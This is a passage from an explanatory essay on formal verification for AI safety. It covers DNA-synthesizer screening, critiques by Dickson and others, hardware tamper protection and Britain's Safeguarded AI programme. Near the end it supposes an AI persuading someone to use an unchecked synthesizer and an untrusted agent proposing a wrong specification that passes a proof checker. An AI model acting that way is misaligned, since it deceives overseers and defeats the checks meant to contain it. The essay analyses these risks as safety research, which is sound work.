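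Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make the genes of a dangerous virus. A proof could help prevent this, but how much it would establish depends on the specification.

The simplest specification is a list of forbidden sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so a machine could run this program:

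```
for each string f on the forbidden list:
    if the order contains f then refuse and stop
print the order
```

The program reaches the last line only if the order contains none of the forbidden strings, so the machine never prints an order containing one, whatever orders people submit. To prove this about a real machine, engineers would have to model the program, the processor and the parts that join the letters together, but no biology. The theorem doesn't include a definition of harm. Experts decided what was harmful when they wrote the list, and the machine will print any dangerous sequence they left out.

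Omohundro has suggested a stricter machine, which would print a sequence only if a governing body had digitally signed it as safe. Engineers could prove that the machine never prints an unsigned sequence, as long as nobody can forge a signature or bypass the hardware. The machine would then reject a new virus by default. The governing body would still have to judge which sequences are safe, without help from the proof.

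In their main example, which goes much further, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a "bioengineering agent" that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. To cover every harmful application, the model would need to include what the sequence does inside cells, how an infection spreads, and what customers might do with their orders.

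In this case the theorem includes the word "harmful", so the word needs a definition. In the one proposed in an appendix, every outcome has a value from 0 to 1, and a default value represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a volunteer in a vaccine trial has a fever for two days, an outcome valued at 0.85, and would otherwise have stayed well, an outcome valued at 0.9. Under the definition, printing the DNA for the vaccine caused harm if the default is 0.9, but not if it is 0.8. The definition is exact, but people have to choose the numbers, and their choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

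| Theorem | What engineers have to model | Where people judge what is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never prints a forbidden string | The machine | When they write the list |
| The machine prints only signed sequences | The machine and the signature scheme | When they decide what to sign |
| The risk of harm from printing this sequence is below a set limit | The machine, cells, epidemics and customers | When they define "harm" in the theorem |

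### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that anyone would soon prove the most ambitious kind of theorem. He argued that if proofs that drones can't crash were remotely practical, some would already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

He used the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars to show what engineers can prove. They formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make the software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

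Dickson thought that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect simulation would need data about the body's starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

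Dickson expected people to obtain, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour, and only for short periods. Guarantees are hard to maintain even for the simpler DNA machines. Owners replace parts and install new software, so someone has to keep checking that the machine in the laboratory still matches the one described in the proof. The list of dangerous sequences also goes out of date as viruses evolve.

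Some readers accused Dickson of attacking a claim nobody had made, since a machine that refuses to print certain pathogens doesn't need a simulated human. They were right about the list and the signatures. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also written that AI would not synthesize biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and the bioengineering agent would have to establish something similar. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also thought that a world model only replaces this problem with another, which is showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people studied directly what could go wrong.

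Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that formal verification shows only that two formal models agree, one describing the program and the other describing what it should do. If the designers of a DNA machine forgot that technicians can print test sequences through a service port, both models could omit the port and still agree. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, in which she looks for dangers in the whole system surrounding a machine.

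### Omohundro's replies

Dickson had written that physics has nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro replied that it has one for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Physicists have tested these theories at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

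This is a good reply to the worry that an unknown force could invalidate a proof about a lock or a chip, but it helps much less with a proof about a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that we can't determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. Suppose a weight on a frictionless spring has 2 joules of energy, and the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre. Stretching the spring by *x* metres takes 50*x*² joules, so the weight can never move more than 20 centimetres from its resting position. We can prove this for all time without calculating where the weight will be at any moment, as we did with the chaotic insect population. But nobody knows of a similar quantity that would limit what a new virus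 can do to a population.

His next example was bridges. Engineers have rules for building bridges that last many decades, and an AI could prove that its design follows those rules. Critics answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a weakness the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and considered this a reason to develop stronger proofs.

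Hardware is central to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, because a program that checks signatures is useless if someone can rewire the machine. They would put the machine's cryptographic keys in a chip with sensors for temperature, pressure, electric fields and other signs of tampering. If the sensors detected an attack, the chip would erase the keys and the machine would stop working. They admit that an attacker could exploit this to disable machines, but the attacker could not use the machines to print a virus.

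Engineers could prove that the chip erases its keys whenever a sensor reading passes some limit. It is much harder to prove that every possible attack would affect a sensor. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it enough. Sensors that watch for outside interference might never detect a flaw built in at the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also want protected factories and hardware that is easy to inspect.

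Omohundro later said that he mainly wanted proofs of more mundane facts, such as that a computation was done correctly or that a component came from a particular source. Such proofs are realistic and valuable, but they don't establish that an AI is safe. A proof about a DNA machine rules out one way of causing a disaster. An AI that could not get past the machine's check might still persuade someone to use an older machine without one. To prove that the AI won't cause an epidemic, engineers would have to rule out every way it could do so, including those that nobody has thought of.

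### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has backed these ideas with £59 million. David Dalrymple became the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks from other AI agents. The aim was to provide the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

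The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would develop languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI systems to use the tools, and other teams would apply the results to real problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of the machine-learning team and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help. Their models have since proved famous theorems, so the shortage of skill at finding proofs, once a strong objection to these proposals, has largely gone.

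According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical equipment. The programme had aimed to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense only if the most dangerous models might stay out of public reach, because a gatekeeper offers no protection against a model that anyone can run without it. ARIA decided that events had disproved that hypothesis.

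Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, adding that countries have become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme has so far produced more theory and modelling than finished systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory teams, some of which have completed their work. They were asked to define common languages for describing uncertain systems, what those systems must do, and the proofs that they do it. In one applied project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and began developing tools with industrial partners. In 2026 ARIA invited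 teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

There is good evidence that verified components can resist attack. Ammann cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which experts repeatedly tried to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood these attacks. For ARIA's own demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers could prove that such a firewall passes only authorized messages, but it would still pass a harmful message from an authorized employee whom an attacker had deceived.

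Ammann expects AI agents to write most of the proofs and to help people write the models and specifications. As proofs become easier to produce, she notes, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to check carefully. She also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from an untrusted agent, but it can't detect that the agent has proposed the wrong specification. For example, an agent that left one virus off the forbidden list could still prove that the machine obeys the list.
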